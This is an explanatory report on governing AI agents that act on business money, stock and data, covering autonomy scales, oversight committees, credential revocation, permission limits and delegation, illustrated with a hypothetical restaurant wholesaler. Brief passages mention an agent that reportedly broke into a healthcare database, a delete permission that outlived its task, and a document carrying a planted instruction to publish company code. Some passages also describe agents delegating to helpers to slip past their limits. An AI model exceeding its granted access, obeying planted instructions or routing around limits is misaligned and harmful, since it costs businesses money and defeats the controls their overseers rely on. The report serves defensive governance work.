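# Governing AI-driven business decisions: oversight bodies, permission boundaries and phased rollout

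## What it means to give an AI system authority over business decisions

Governing AI-driven business decisions means deciding what a company's AI systems may do with its money, stock, data and software, who may permit it, and how the company can withdraw that permission. Businesses have used software to recommend prices and flag suspicious payments for decades, but either a person decided whether to act on the output, or the software followed a fixed rule that someone had written out in full. Many businesses now let an AI system both choose an action and carry it out. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to handle its many small supplier negotiations. A person reviewing recommendations can catch a mistake before it costs the company money, but when the system acts by itself, a bad payment may leave the account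 before anyone checks it.

### From advice to action

A hypothetical wholesaler sells supplies to restaurants. It receives 24,000 refund requests a year, about 66 a day, averaging $60 each, so it would pay out $1.44 million a year if it granted them all. It also places stock orders of up to $10,000 each. The managers want an AI system to take over part of the refund handling and part of the ordering.

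Suppose a restaurant reports that a $60 case of glasses arrived broken. If the AI system only advises, it reads the message, looks up the order and recommends a refund, and a clerk decides whether to pay. If the system decides, it approves the refund, and a clerk or a payment program sends the money without reviewing the decision. If the system acts, it sends the $60 itself.

Technical access determines whether an AI system can act on its decisions, for example by sending money, but whether it advises or decides depends on the clerk. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen has handed over the decision, even if the company still thinks of the system as an adviser. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking "automation bias". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a technical proposal for controlling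 agents, describes similar levels of authority: observe, propose, act after approval, act alone within limits, and pass some of that authority on to other agents. It lets a business cap the value of what a system proposes, even when the system cannot carry anything out. Such a cap is useful because a tired clerk might approve a $6,000 refund without checking it properly.

The wholesaler has to decide who may grant the AI system authority over refunds or orders, which resources that authority covers and to what extent, and what evidence would justify expanding it.

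### The Singapore framework and the basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for answering them comes from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that build or buy AI agents. IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version on 22 January 2026 in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies. The guide has four parts:

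- assessing the risks and limiting the agent's powers before it starts work;
- making named people accountable for it, with points at which someone must approve;
- technical controls, testing and monitoring;
- giving the people who use the agent the information and training they need.

Compliance with Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Another law firm, Rödl (2026), expects the guidance may still shape what supervisors look for. When a member of parliament asked in August whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) still described the framework as guidance. In October, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database,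 a Singapore minister said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to Tan (2026) in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. A week later, the government released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026) linked the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

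An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take several steps towards a goal, rather than only producing text for a person. IMDA concedes that there is no consensus definition. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a useful test for whether a job needs an agent: can the business define success without specifying every step? A rule such as "refund any unopened item returned within 30 days" does not need an agent, because an ordinary program can apply it. The broken glasses are a better candidate, since the right next step might be to look at a photograph, check the courier's record or ask the restaurant a question. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies abroad advise businesses to consider other remedies for repetitive work too, including dropping a low-value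 process.

A tool is software that lets the agent do something beyond writing text, such as looking up an order, changing a database or sending a payment. A credential is what a system accepts as proof that a person or program may use it, such as a password or an access key. An agent with a payment tool but no valid credential for the company's account cannot make payments from that account. An operational resource is anything a business runs on that an action can use up, change or commit, including money, stock, data, software systems, staff time, contracts and credentials.

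An action is reversible if the business can restore the earlier state by its own efforts, at a tolerable cost and before the change has done harm. Otherwise it is irreversible. IMDA's example of a reversible action is scheduling a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, and its example of an irreversible one is sending an email to an outside party. A mistaken refund is also irreversible, because the wholesaler needs the restaurant's agreement to get its $60 back. An action can become irreversible over time. The wholesaler may be able to cancel a stock order at noon but not at four o'clock, once the supplier has loaded the lorry.

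### Action space and autonomy

How much an agent can do depends on its action space and its autonomy. Its action space is the full range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides what to do and when without a person's instruction or approval. A company can reduce an agent's autonomy without removing any of its tools by making it follow a detailed procedure or wait for approval.

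Either can be large while the other is small. IMDA gives a software engineering agent as an example, and the wholesaler's case is another.

| Combination | Software agent, from IMDA | Agent at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Small action space, little autonomy | Lists files, but needs approval to read one | Opens a single refund request when a clerk tells it to |
| Small action space, much autonomy | Searches and reads any file to find a fault, but changes nothing | Hunts through stock records all night for errors, but can only write a report |
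| Large action space, little autonomy | Browses the web and modifies files, with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure | Can pay refunds, order stock and write to suppliers, but a clerk approves each step |
| Large action space, much autonomy | Browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently | Has the same tools and uses them without approval |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give a purer example of the second combination: an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has low authority and medium autonomy. Feng and colleagues call the first property agency, while Trumpler and colleagues and the Forum call it authority, meaning the decisions or actions that an agent has permission to take. Defining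 authority as permission needs care, because a tool can have access to more than anyone in the business decided it should.

This distinction helps in assessing risk. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad an error would be, while its autonomy affects how likely an error is. The wholesaler can therefore reduce the risk in two ways. Taking away the ordering tool limits the damage an error can do. Making the agent follow a written procedure makes errors less likely but doesn't change the damage they could do.

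In practice, how much autonomy an agent should have depends partly on its tools. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Developers would have to renew a certificate after adding a tool, because a new tool changes when the agent should ask a person. More autonomy does not reliably improve or worsen results. Trumpler and colleagues varied autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which each firm in a supply chain orders from the next one up, and found only a weak link between autonomy and cost. Firms far from the final customer did better with more autonomy, while firms close to the customer did worse. A simulated game is weak evidence about a real warehouse, but the result suggests setting autonomy separately for each job.

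### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA grades the human side of autonomy in four levels, which are easiest to follow with the broken glasses.

- Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action. The clerk still handles all 66 requests a day, with a draft answer to each.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. It looks up the order and the delivery record alone, then stops before paying.
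- Agent operates, human approves: the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The $60 probably goes out at once, and a much larger refund waits.
- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. IMDA itself cites Feng and colleagues, whose five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's scale has no separate level for the consultant role, in which the agent leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. At Feng and colleagues' top level, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch, whereas IMDA's top level requires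 only that the agent work without approvals. A buyer told that a product runs at "level four" therefore needs to know which scale the vendor is using.

All these scales specify when a person must be involved, but they don't measure whether that person pays attention. For example, Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that earns revenue alone and one that needs a user's simple approval to do so carry similar risks in practice.

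Singapore's guidance is unclear about whether small irreversible payments need human review. MDDI (2026) told parliament in May that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review, and IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions. Taken literally, this would require a person to review every $60 refund. Yet IMDA's third level allows payments below a set amount to go through, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The more workable reading is that irreversibility matters in proportion to the sum. A business can accept losing $60 to a mistaken refund, though not necessarily if the same mistake repeats several hundred times.

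### Controlling money without being able to pay

Suppose the wholesaler gives an agent only one tool, which lets it correct the recorded stock figure when a count looks wrong. The agent cannot make payments and has no bank credential. A separate, ordinary program reads the same figure and orders paper napkins, at $14 a case, whenever the record falls below 200 cases. It orders enough to bring the record up to 700. If the warehouse holds 500 cases but the agent records 150, the program orders 550 more, and the wholesaler owes a supplier $7,700 for napkins it doesn't need.

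The agent can make only one kind of internal edit and no transactions, but that edit affects how much the company spends. The agent can set the bill anywhere between $7,014 and $9,800 by writing a whole number from 0 to 199, and it can stop the company from buying at all by writing 900 when the shelves are nearly bare. A definition of control must therefore be based on effects. An AI system controls a resource to the extent that its choices can determine whether, when or how much of the resource the business commits, with no independent decision in between. By that definition, the agent controls money within narrow bounds, since it cannot pick the supplier or the price, or send funds to a stranger.

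The ordering program has no latitude, so whoever picks the figure picks the order. The definition covers only those who can choose the figure, which excludes a working sensor because it has no choice about its reading. A warehouse worker who types in the counts does have a choice, and so does the agent. Accountants already treat that choice as a form of power. They divide the authorising, recording and handling of assets among different people, a practice known as segregation of duties, which the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* includes among control activities.

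Adding a human approver may or may not change who controls a decision. If a purchasing manager checks each order only against the stock screen, she sees 150 cases and approves, but the agent wrote that figure, so it still controls the spending. If she compares the figure with yesterday's physical count, she decides independently, and the agent influences the spending but no longer controls it.

None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. IMDA illustrates a cascading error with an inventory figure that an AI system makes up by mistake, which leads later steps to reorder too much or too little. The World Economic Forum calls outputs with significant legal, financial or other impact "consequential events", and it wants explicit checkpoints for them because their effects can extend beyond the system that produced them. Here the checkpoint belongs between the edit and the order, because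 the agent can undo its edit in a second but the supplier may hold the wholesaler to the purchase. Before giving the agent even a simple editing tool, the wholesaler needs to find out which other programs act on the figures the agent can change.

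## Oversight bodies and the power to grant or withdraw authority

An oversight body is a person or group with the power to grant, restrict and withdraw an AI system's authority. Suppose the wholesaler's warehouse manager wants the agent that corrects stock figures, and its developer thinks it is ready. Neither has much reason to ask whether another program turns those figures into purchase orders. An oversight body separate from both of them has to be able to ask, refuse the agent until there is an answer, and withdraw it later if the answer was wrong.

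### Five powers

In practice an oversight body needs five powers:

- approving or refusing a particular use of an AI system;
- setting limits on what the system may do;
- demanding evidence, such as test results and records of past actions;
- suspending the system;
- withdrawing its credentials.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials is a more reliable way to stop its payments than suspending it. Someone may restart a suspended agent, and a forgotten second copy may still be running, but once the bank has cancelled the agent's credential, no copy can use it to pay anyone. The oversight body can have a technician carry out its order, provided that the technician must do so at once and has no right to overrule it.

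Suppose a committee can object to the refund agent but cannot switch it off. The committee meets monthly to review complaints. In June it notices that the agent is paying claims for goods the wholesaler never delivered, and it records an objection. The head of customer service leaves the agent running because he likes the shorter queue. By the July meeting, the agent will have handled about 2,000 more requests, worth $120,000. Under the definition, the committee is an adviser and the head of customer service is the oversight body, even if the organisation chart shows otherwise. A rule requiring IT to suspend any agent the committee objects to would change this.

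A committee can also formally hold all five powers but be unable to use them, for instance because nobody knows which credential the agent uses. Dave Chatterjee's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (INFORMS, 2026) describes emergency switches that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

An advisory ethics panel usually fails the test too. *Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, mentions an "Ethics Review Board" as one way to keep AI systems in line with a company's values. Such a panel might usefully ask whether the refund agent treats small cafés worse than restaurant chains, but it only advises unless its findings bind someone who can act on them.

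The team that builds the agent can probably switch it off in a minute but shouldn't decide how much of the company's money to put at risk. Chatterjee argues that executives must settle in business terms which decisions an agent may make unsupervised, and cannot leave that to the builders.

### Which layer decides what

In a company of any size, several people and groups share the work. IMDA gives an example that divides it among leaders, product teams, security teams and users, but accepts that every organisation will differ. A fuller division also includes a cross-departmental committee and an internal auditor.

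| Layer | What it decides | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Board | How much risk the company accepts, and what AI systems may never do | No agent may sign a loan |
| Executives | Company policy, budget and who sits on the committee | The managing director appoints the members |
| Cross-functional committee | Whether each use goes ahead, and within what limits | It approves the refund agent but refuses it an ordering tool |
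| Use-case owner | Whether the use still serves its purpose, and whether to narrow or stop it | The head of customer service pauses refunds during a product recall |
| Security team | Which credentials the system gets and how to protect them | IT gives the agent its own payment credential |
| Internal audit | Nothing about the system; it reports on whether the others did their jobs | The auditor checks that IT really cancelled an old credential |

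The committee needs people from several departments because each sees only part of the effect. Customer service knows how long restaurants wait for an answer, and finance knows what the company has paid. Only someone in IT is likely to know that the napkin program reads the stock record.

The use-case owner, the named manager who answers for one use, should be able to reduce an agent's authority without approval, but not increase it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The same principle applies to spending, so a buyer who may sign orders only up to $2,000 can't authorise an agent to place orders of $10,000.

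### Builder, approver and checker

Companies had to divide such work long before they had AI agents, and the best-known scheme is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In the model, according to the IIA:

- The first line runs the business and manages the risks that come with it.
- The second line supplies expertise, monitors those risks and challenges the first line's choices.
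- The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of whether all this works.

At the wholesaler, the head of customer service is in the first line when she runs the refund agent. A finance manager who questions the agent's limits is in the second, and the auditor is in the third.

The Three Lines Model began as "three lines of defence", which British financial regulators found many firms using in 2003, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by the risk-software company Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dropped "defence" from the name in 2020. It published a new statement on 8 July 2026, announced in its *Statements of Position*, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the core structure is the same.

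In this scheme, a committee that approves AI systems is part of management because approving an agent is a management decision. This holds even if most of its members come from risk or security, since the IIA's 2020 paper states that second-line roles are never fully independent of management. Internal auditors can't vote on the committee because they protect their independence by staying out of management decisions. They also decline to vouch for anything they were recently responsible for.

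The lines are roles rather than departments, and the IIA allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles. So the model alone doesn't require a company to separate the builder from the approver. The better reason to separate them is that an approver may notice what the builder missed. A developer who never thought of orders that arrive in two deliveries will neither program the agent for them nor test it on them, so the test results won't reveal the gap. A finance manager who has paid such claims twice might ask how the agent handles them. The checker should be a third person because an approver who audits her own approvals may have to report her own mistake to the board.

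Small companies have few people to assign to oversight. The wholesaler could reasonably pay its outside accountant to do the checking, so that no employee has to audit a close colleague.

The 2026 statement permits a chief audit executive to take on second-line work with safeguards. Protecht objects that safeguards don't resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. AI makes this problem more likely, because the auditor may be one of the few people in the company who understands controls, and managers will ask her to design them. If she does, someone else should audit them.

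### What the ISO standards ask

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), *Artificial intelligence — Management system*, sets requirements against which a company can seek certification. Top management must establish an AI policy, assign responsibilities and authorities, and name someone to report on how the system of controls performs. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. "Designated management" must approve the plan for dealing with those risks and accept whatever risk remains.

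That last duty comes closest to the power of approval. At the wholesaler, it would mean that a particular manager accepts that the refund agent will sometimes pay a false claim. The standard also requires regular management reviews and impartial internal audits. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) says that an outside firm or employees who don't run the system can do the audits. The clauses on leadership and risk let the company decide how much an agent may spend and who can switch it off, so a certificate doesn't prove that a working oversight body exists.

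ISO/IEC 38507 (2022), *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations*, provides guidance for boards and other governing bodies. The governing body stays accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability. It should not attribute responsibility to the AI system. Management chooses particular tools, within the board's guidance. The board should learn enough about AI to give that guidance, strengthen its subcommittees where necessary, and be willing to change or abort projects.

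The standard defines oversight as monitoring how the organisation carries out its policies. A committee that can only raise objections could meet that definition, but it could not abort a project. This is a reason to write the power to stop projects into a committee's rules instead of relying on the word "oversight".

ISO/IEC 38507 also gives a good reason for a layer between the board and the agent. A colleague would understand an instruction to defer credit repayment "until after the holidays", but it is too imprecise for an AI system. Similarly, if the wholesaler's board asks for generosity towards loyal customers, clerks can work out what it means, but the committee has to define for the agent which customers count as loyal and how much its concessions to them may cost.

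### PwC Singapore's four roles

The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore has an application that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. Its three agents work mostly in sequence, drawing on templates that PwC maintains and returning to earlier steps when they need more material. IMDA's framework describes how the firm splits responsibility for the application.

- The use-case owner confirms that the application serves a legitimate business need and suits its purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
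- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess risk, security and compliance, and advises on controls over tools, models, access rights and data sources.
- The AI Factory, PwC's in-house development team, designs and maintains the application, builds its guardrails and watches for changes in the underlying models.
- Subject specialists review each draft for accuracy, completeness and agreement with the firm's methods, then approve it before anyone relies on it.

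This arrangement clearly makes the owner responsible for choosing a suitable use and the developers responsible for helping users cope with model updates. But the risk team advises, and none of the four descriptions includes authority to suspend the application. The AI Factory also monitors what it built. These gaps probably matter little for drafts, because a specialist has to approve them. The wholesaler would need to fill the gaps before copying the arrangement for refunds.

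### MSD's levels and routes

The drug company MSD has 75,000 employees and uses AI agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents for quality. Sending every agent to one committee would overwhelm it, so MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, using factors such as what an agent may do, how closely people oversee it and what data it can reach. The route to approval changes as the level rises, according to IMDA.

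| Level of agency | Route |
|---|---|
| Lower | A lightweight process that moves quickly |
| Middle | MSD's established AI impact assessment |
| Higher | Escalation to enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate |
| Highest | Technical measures beyond monitoring, including software that enforces policy while the agent runs |

MSD was still building the enforcement software when IMDA published the case, and intended to have it in place before enabling higher levels of autonomy. Even careful human approval is evidently not enough for the most autonomous agents. MSD also confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own products by default.

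A team in a hurry has an incentive to describe its agent as low-level, so someone outside the team should assign the level. An honest team could also get it wrong. It might class the wholesaler's stock-correction agent as low-level because the agent can't make payments, and overlook the napkin orders its edits trigger. The form should therefore cover the downstream effects of the agent's actions as well as the tools it has.

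The companies themselves reported both cases, and neither account includes figures on errors prevented or delays caused. The cases describe designs that large organisations found workable, but they don't show that the designs reduce harm.

### Why the model's supplier cannot do the job

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that final say over a consequential business action should normally sit with the organisation that authorises the action and bears its results, rather than with the AI model's supplier. The supplier tests the model, knows it best and can cut off a customer's access, but it may not know the customer's contracts, the other party's standing, the chain of approvals or how much damage one act could do. Wang calls the danger of giving the supplier final say "authority without consequence".

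In the napkin example, the supplier's servers would receive only a well-formed, harmless-looking request to change a stock count. Nothing in the request would show that the new count is wrong or that another program will place an order because of it.

The wholesaler could give the supplier some of the missing information by sending its warehouse counts and a map of its programs. But the supplier still wouldn't have to pay for the napkins, and it wouldn't lose customers if it blocked a genuine refund and an angry restaurant went elsewhere. Unless a contract shifts these losses to the supplier, it has little reason to strike the same balance as the wholesaler would.

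Wang's conclusion strengthens the case for a system that Wang promotes for recording and approving agents' actions. However, the paper's comparison of public frameworks gives the conclusion some independent support. The United States and Singapore frameworks place responsibility strongly with the organisations using AI, while the European Union's leans more towards providers but keeps separate duties for users.

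The supplier still has work that no customer can do. Wang leaves the supplier strong authority over whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and the supplier may be the first to learn of a new weakness. A business should therefore get information from its supplier but make the decision itself. IMDA suggests asking outside vendors to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to provide logs of tool use. If a vendor can't provide this, the business should narrow the use or consider another product.

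### A charter for the wholesaler

The wholesaler can put most of this on one page:

- Members: The finance director chairs. The operations director, the IT security lead, the head of customer service and the purchasing manager also vote, but nobody votes on a system that he or she built or owns. The outside accountant, who audits the committee's work, attends without a vote.
- Powers: No AI system may act on the company's money, stock, data or software until the committee has approved the use, its limits and a named owner in writing. The committee may demand any test result or record. It may suspend a system or withdraw its credentials, and IT must carry out the order at once. An approval lapses after six months, or earlier if the system gets a new tool or a new model.
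- Meetings: The committee meets monthly. Between meetings, the chair and one other member may approve a system that only reads data, if no other program acts on its output. They answer within three working days, and silence means no.
- Emergency authority: Any voting member, the system's owner or the IT employee on duty may suspend a system alone. Only the committee may restart it, and it meets within one working day to decide.
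- Register: IT keeps one list of all AI systems, with each one's owner, purpose, tools, credentials, limits, approval date and the person who can revoke its access. The list also names every program that acts on what the system writes. IT issues credentials only to systems on the list.

One person can stop an agent, but only the committee can restart it, because stopping an agent too late can do more harm than stopping it needlessly. If an employee suspends the refund agent needlessly, clerks have to answer about 66 requests by hand that day. If the agent keeps paying false claims until the committee meets, the wholesaler may never get the money back.

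The entry for the stock-correction agent would have exposed the napkin problem before approval, because someone would have had to write down the ordering program. IMDA likewise recommends issuing and tracking agents' identities centrally, to avoid what it calls agent sprawl. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) asks executives whether their company can list every agent it has, trace what each did in the past 24 hours, and revoke any agent's access within minutes. These three questions would make a good annual test of the charter, and the wholesaler should answer the last by timing an actual revocation.

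### Objections to oversight committees

The most common complaint about committees is that they are slow. A monthly meeting could delay a harmless reporting tool for weeks, while an agent can make thousands of decisions between meetings. Using different routes for different levels, as MSD does, addresses the first problem. To address the second, the committee should set limits in advance rather than review individual refunds. Software enforces those limits, and individuals can stop the agent without waiting for a meeting.

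Committees can also dilute responsibility. If five people approve a bad agent, each can blame the other four. Chatterjee regards fragmented accountability, where no single function owns what an agent does, as a root cause of risk. Naming an owner and recording votes help, but it is unfair to hold the owner responsible for an agent she can't control, so the charter lets her suspend the system on her own authority.

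A more serious objection is that the members may not understand what they are approving. *Mind the Governance Gap*, published by the investor advisory firm ISS in March 2026, reports that only 16% of 3,048 US companies disclosed a director with specialised AI skills. ISS also warns against relying on a "lone expert". Among the larger S&P 500 companies, about a fifth of non-executive directors had such skills in June, according to Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI*.

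Many of the questions an oversight committee should ask are about the business. A purchasing manager doesn't need to understand machine learning to ask what the largest possible order is, or which programs read the stock record. But she may well be unable to tell whether 500 successful test cases are a fair sample of real claims. A committee in that position should get outside help or approve something smaller, because approval based on a confident presentation provides little oversight.

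Finally, staff can go around the process. A clerk with a backlog can connect an agent to the refund system with her own password, and the agent will never appear in the register. Chatterjee reports that organisations frequently can't produce a complete list of their agents. Central control of credentials makes evasion harder, although it can't prevent an employee from lending out her own. Fewer people will bother to evade the process if a simple approval takes only three days. A committee that refuses nearly everything may know less about the company's agents than a more permissive one, because more staff will go around it.

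### How many boards oversee AI, and does it help?

Outsiders mostly see only what companies disclose. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. It found that 32% of the 100 largest acknowledged no AI risk, and it estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

Disclosure of board oversight of AI varies greatly with company size. In the ISS sample, 8% of companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI and 9% disclosed a policy on it. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reports that just over half of the S&P 100 disclosed board-level oversight, but fewer than a third disclosed both oversight and a formal policy. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate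 Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). The practice is spreading fast among the largest companies. In a review by the consultancy EY (2025), around 40% of companies disclosed giving a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

These figures don't measure the committees' powers. Saeri and colleagues point out that disclosure can mislead, since a company may manage a risk without disclosing it or mention a risk it doesn't manage. EY found that companies usually assign AI oversight to the audit committee, but audit committees are less likely than other committees to have that responsibility written into their charters. Some of the boards counted may therefore be able only to object, like the committee described earlier.

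Evidence that board oversight changes outcomes is thin. ISS found that, in the five leading sectors, AI-skilled directors and formal AI policies tended to go together, though many companies had the director without the policy. Having a policy also doesn't show that outcomes improved. A press report quoted on a blog by Currier mentions an MIT study linking AI-savvy boards to competitive advantage, but successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors, and a competitive advantage doesn't mean a company makes fewer harmful decisions.

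Annual reports can't show how often AI causes harm, because companies rarely describe such harm in them. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) covers 9,821 UK reports and identifies passages about harm from AI in only seven. According to the paper, the low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen.

The best reason for optimism comes from greenhouse gas reporting. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research by Downar and colleagues that Saeri and colleagues cite. This was an effect of compulsory disclosure, not oversight committees, and it depended on companies being able to measure their emissions. To learn whether its own committee helps, the wholesaler would have to start by counting wrong refunds and unneeded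 orders before and after the committee begins work.

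## Permission boundaries on money, data and operational systems

A permission boundary is an enforced limit on the resources, actions, amounts and times open to an AI system. Software can enforce only limits that someone has spelled out, so an oversight committee's general approval of a refund agent is not enough. A program can check whether a refund exceeds $250, but not whether the agent "handles refunds sensibly". To draw a boundary, the wholesaler first has to list its operational resources.

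### The resource register

The wholesaler's charter already requires a list of AI systems. A second list, the resource register, covers what those systems act on. Part of it might look like this:

| Resource | Where it sits | Who answers for it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund money | Account at the payment provider | Finance director | Cash for suppliers and wages |
| Stock orders | Ordering program | Purchasing manager | Supplier contracts, warehouse space |
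| Stock counts | Warehouse database | Operations director | The program that orders napkins |
| Customers' payment details | Customer database | Head of customer service | Invoices, and possibly refunds |
| Access keys | Credential store | IT security lead | Every agent and program |
| Clerks' time | Refund queue | Head of customer service | How long restaurants wait |

Clerks' time belongs on the list because an agent that passes on too many doubtful cases uses it up.

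The last column is the hardest to fill in. Customers' payment details are data, but they can also determine where money goes. Suppose one agent pays refunds to whatever account the customer database lists, and another agent cleans up that database. Neither agent can send money to a stranger alone, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions combine across agents in this way, and proposes looking for dangerous combinations before the agents run. The wholesaler can do a simple version by hand, checking for each resource which agents can change it and which can act on the result. This case is easy to fix: the refund program should take the destination account from the payment provider's record of the original sale, which neither agent can edit.

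### What a permission contains

A usable permission specifies which system it covers, which action it allows, for what amount, how often, with whom, for what purpose, and until when. Security specialists set each of these limits by the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs.

A permission that names only the refund tool allows a $40,000 refund as well as a $40 one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what amount or recipient the agent enters, and how much data comes back.

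Five verbs cover most actions: read, propose, write, delete and pay. They are listed very roughly from least to most dangerous, but even reading can leak a customer list, and a write to the stock record can commit the wholesaler to buying $7,700 of napkins.

The committee set the refund agent's $250 limit by weighing likely losses against the cost of having clerks review more claims.

| Question | Refund agent's permission |
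|---|---|
| Which system? | Order records, delivery records, customers' messages and the payment provider's refund function |
| Which action? | Read the records and messages; pay refunds within the limits; propose larger ones to a clerk. No writing to records, no deleting |
| What amount? | At most $250 per refund, and never more than the customer paid for the item |
| How often? | At most $5,000 a day in total, and one refund per item |
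| With whom? | Only the customer who placed the order, by the original payment method |
| For what purpose? | Goods that arrived damaged, arrived wrong or never arrived |
| Until when? | Six months after approval, or earlier if the agent gets a new tool or a new model |

Anything the table leaves out goes to a clerk. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.

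Because refunds can only go back to the original card or account, a thief who fools the agent can't divert the money to a new one. A dishonest customer can still claim a refund for glasses that arrived intact, and a customer who has closed the original account will need a clerk's help.

Purpose is the hardest field to enforce. The agent supplies the reason for each refund, so a program that checks only for a valid reason code will accept "damaged" whether or not anything broke. The program can also compare the reason with a record the agent can't change, such as rejecting "never arrived" when the courier has a delivery signature.

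Expiry dates need testing too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined commercial agents by granting permissions, revoking them and trying again. In Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, a task kept its permission to delete files after the user began a new task and could use it again after a restart, although a warning had implied that the permission would end with the new task. The wholesaler should put the expiry date in the payment credential, then attempt a refund the day after the credential expires.

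### Three approvals for every action

The table describes only the agent's own grant. The software allows an action only if that grant, the permissions of the person who delegated the task, and the company's current policy all allow it.

For amounts, this means the lowest limit applies. Suppose the agent's grant allows $250, and the head of customer service, who delegated the work, may refund up to $1,000. If the company lowers its cap on automatic refunds to $100 during a wave of false claims, the agent's limit becomes $100 at once. If a new head of customer service takes over with authority for only $200, the agent's limit can't exceed $200 even after the wave has passed. In both cases, the limit changes without anyone editing the agent's grant.

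In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li build a similar test into access control software. An agent can use a resource only if a person with access to it has delegated authority to the agent, and both the delegation and the agent's current session cover that resource. They prove that, under stated conditions, every permission an agent holds traces back to a person who has it, but this guarantee covers only actions that pass through the check. In tests on artificial data, the median check took less than seven milliseconds even with about 786,000 recorded relationships, though a minority of checks took much longer.

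When an agent works overnight, there is no clerk present whose permissions the software could check. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a long-lived delegation that doesn't authorize payments on its own. The system uses it at the start of each work cycle to issue a short-lived permission tied to the latest policy. In their design, the strictest verdict always applies, and a reviewer's approval can't expand what the agent may do. The wholesaler's $250 limit should work the same way. A clerk who agrees to a $600 refund should pay it with her own credential and under her own limit, rather than authorize the agent to pay it. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

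### Why authority must shrink in delegation

Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. If authority could increase with delegation, an agent could get around its own limits. For example, a refund agent with a $250 limit could ask a helper with a $1,000 limit to pay a $900 claim.

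The helper's authority should therefore never exceed the delegating agent's, and should usually be much smaller. A helper that only looks up delivery records doesn't need a payment tool. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a planning agent that lets one helper read design documents and another change code. If a document contains a planted instruction to publish the company's code, the helper reading it can't carry out the instruction because it has no access to the code.

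This protection is incomplete because the reading helper can still return a misleading summary, and the planning agent might then ask the coding helper to do the damage with valid permissions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings of the original request can spread quickly through longer chains if each agent just complies. They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

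All payments under one grant should count against one shared daily total. Suppose the refund agent has limits of $250 per refund and $5,000 a day, and it creates three helpers with the same limits. If each helper's payments are counted separately, the three can together pay out $15,000 a day, even though none has more authority than the agent that created it.

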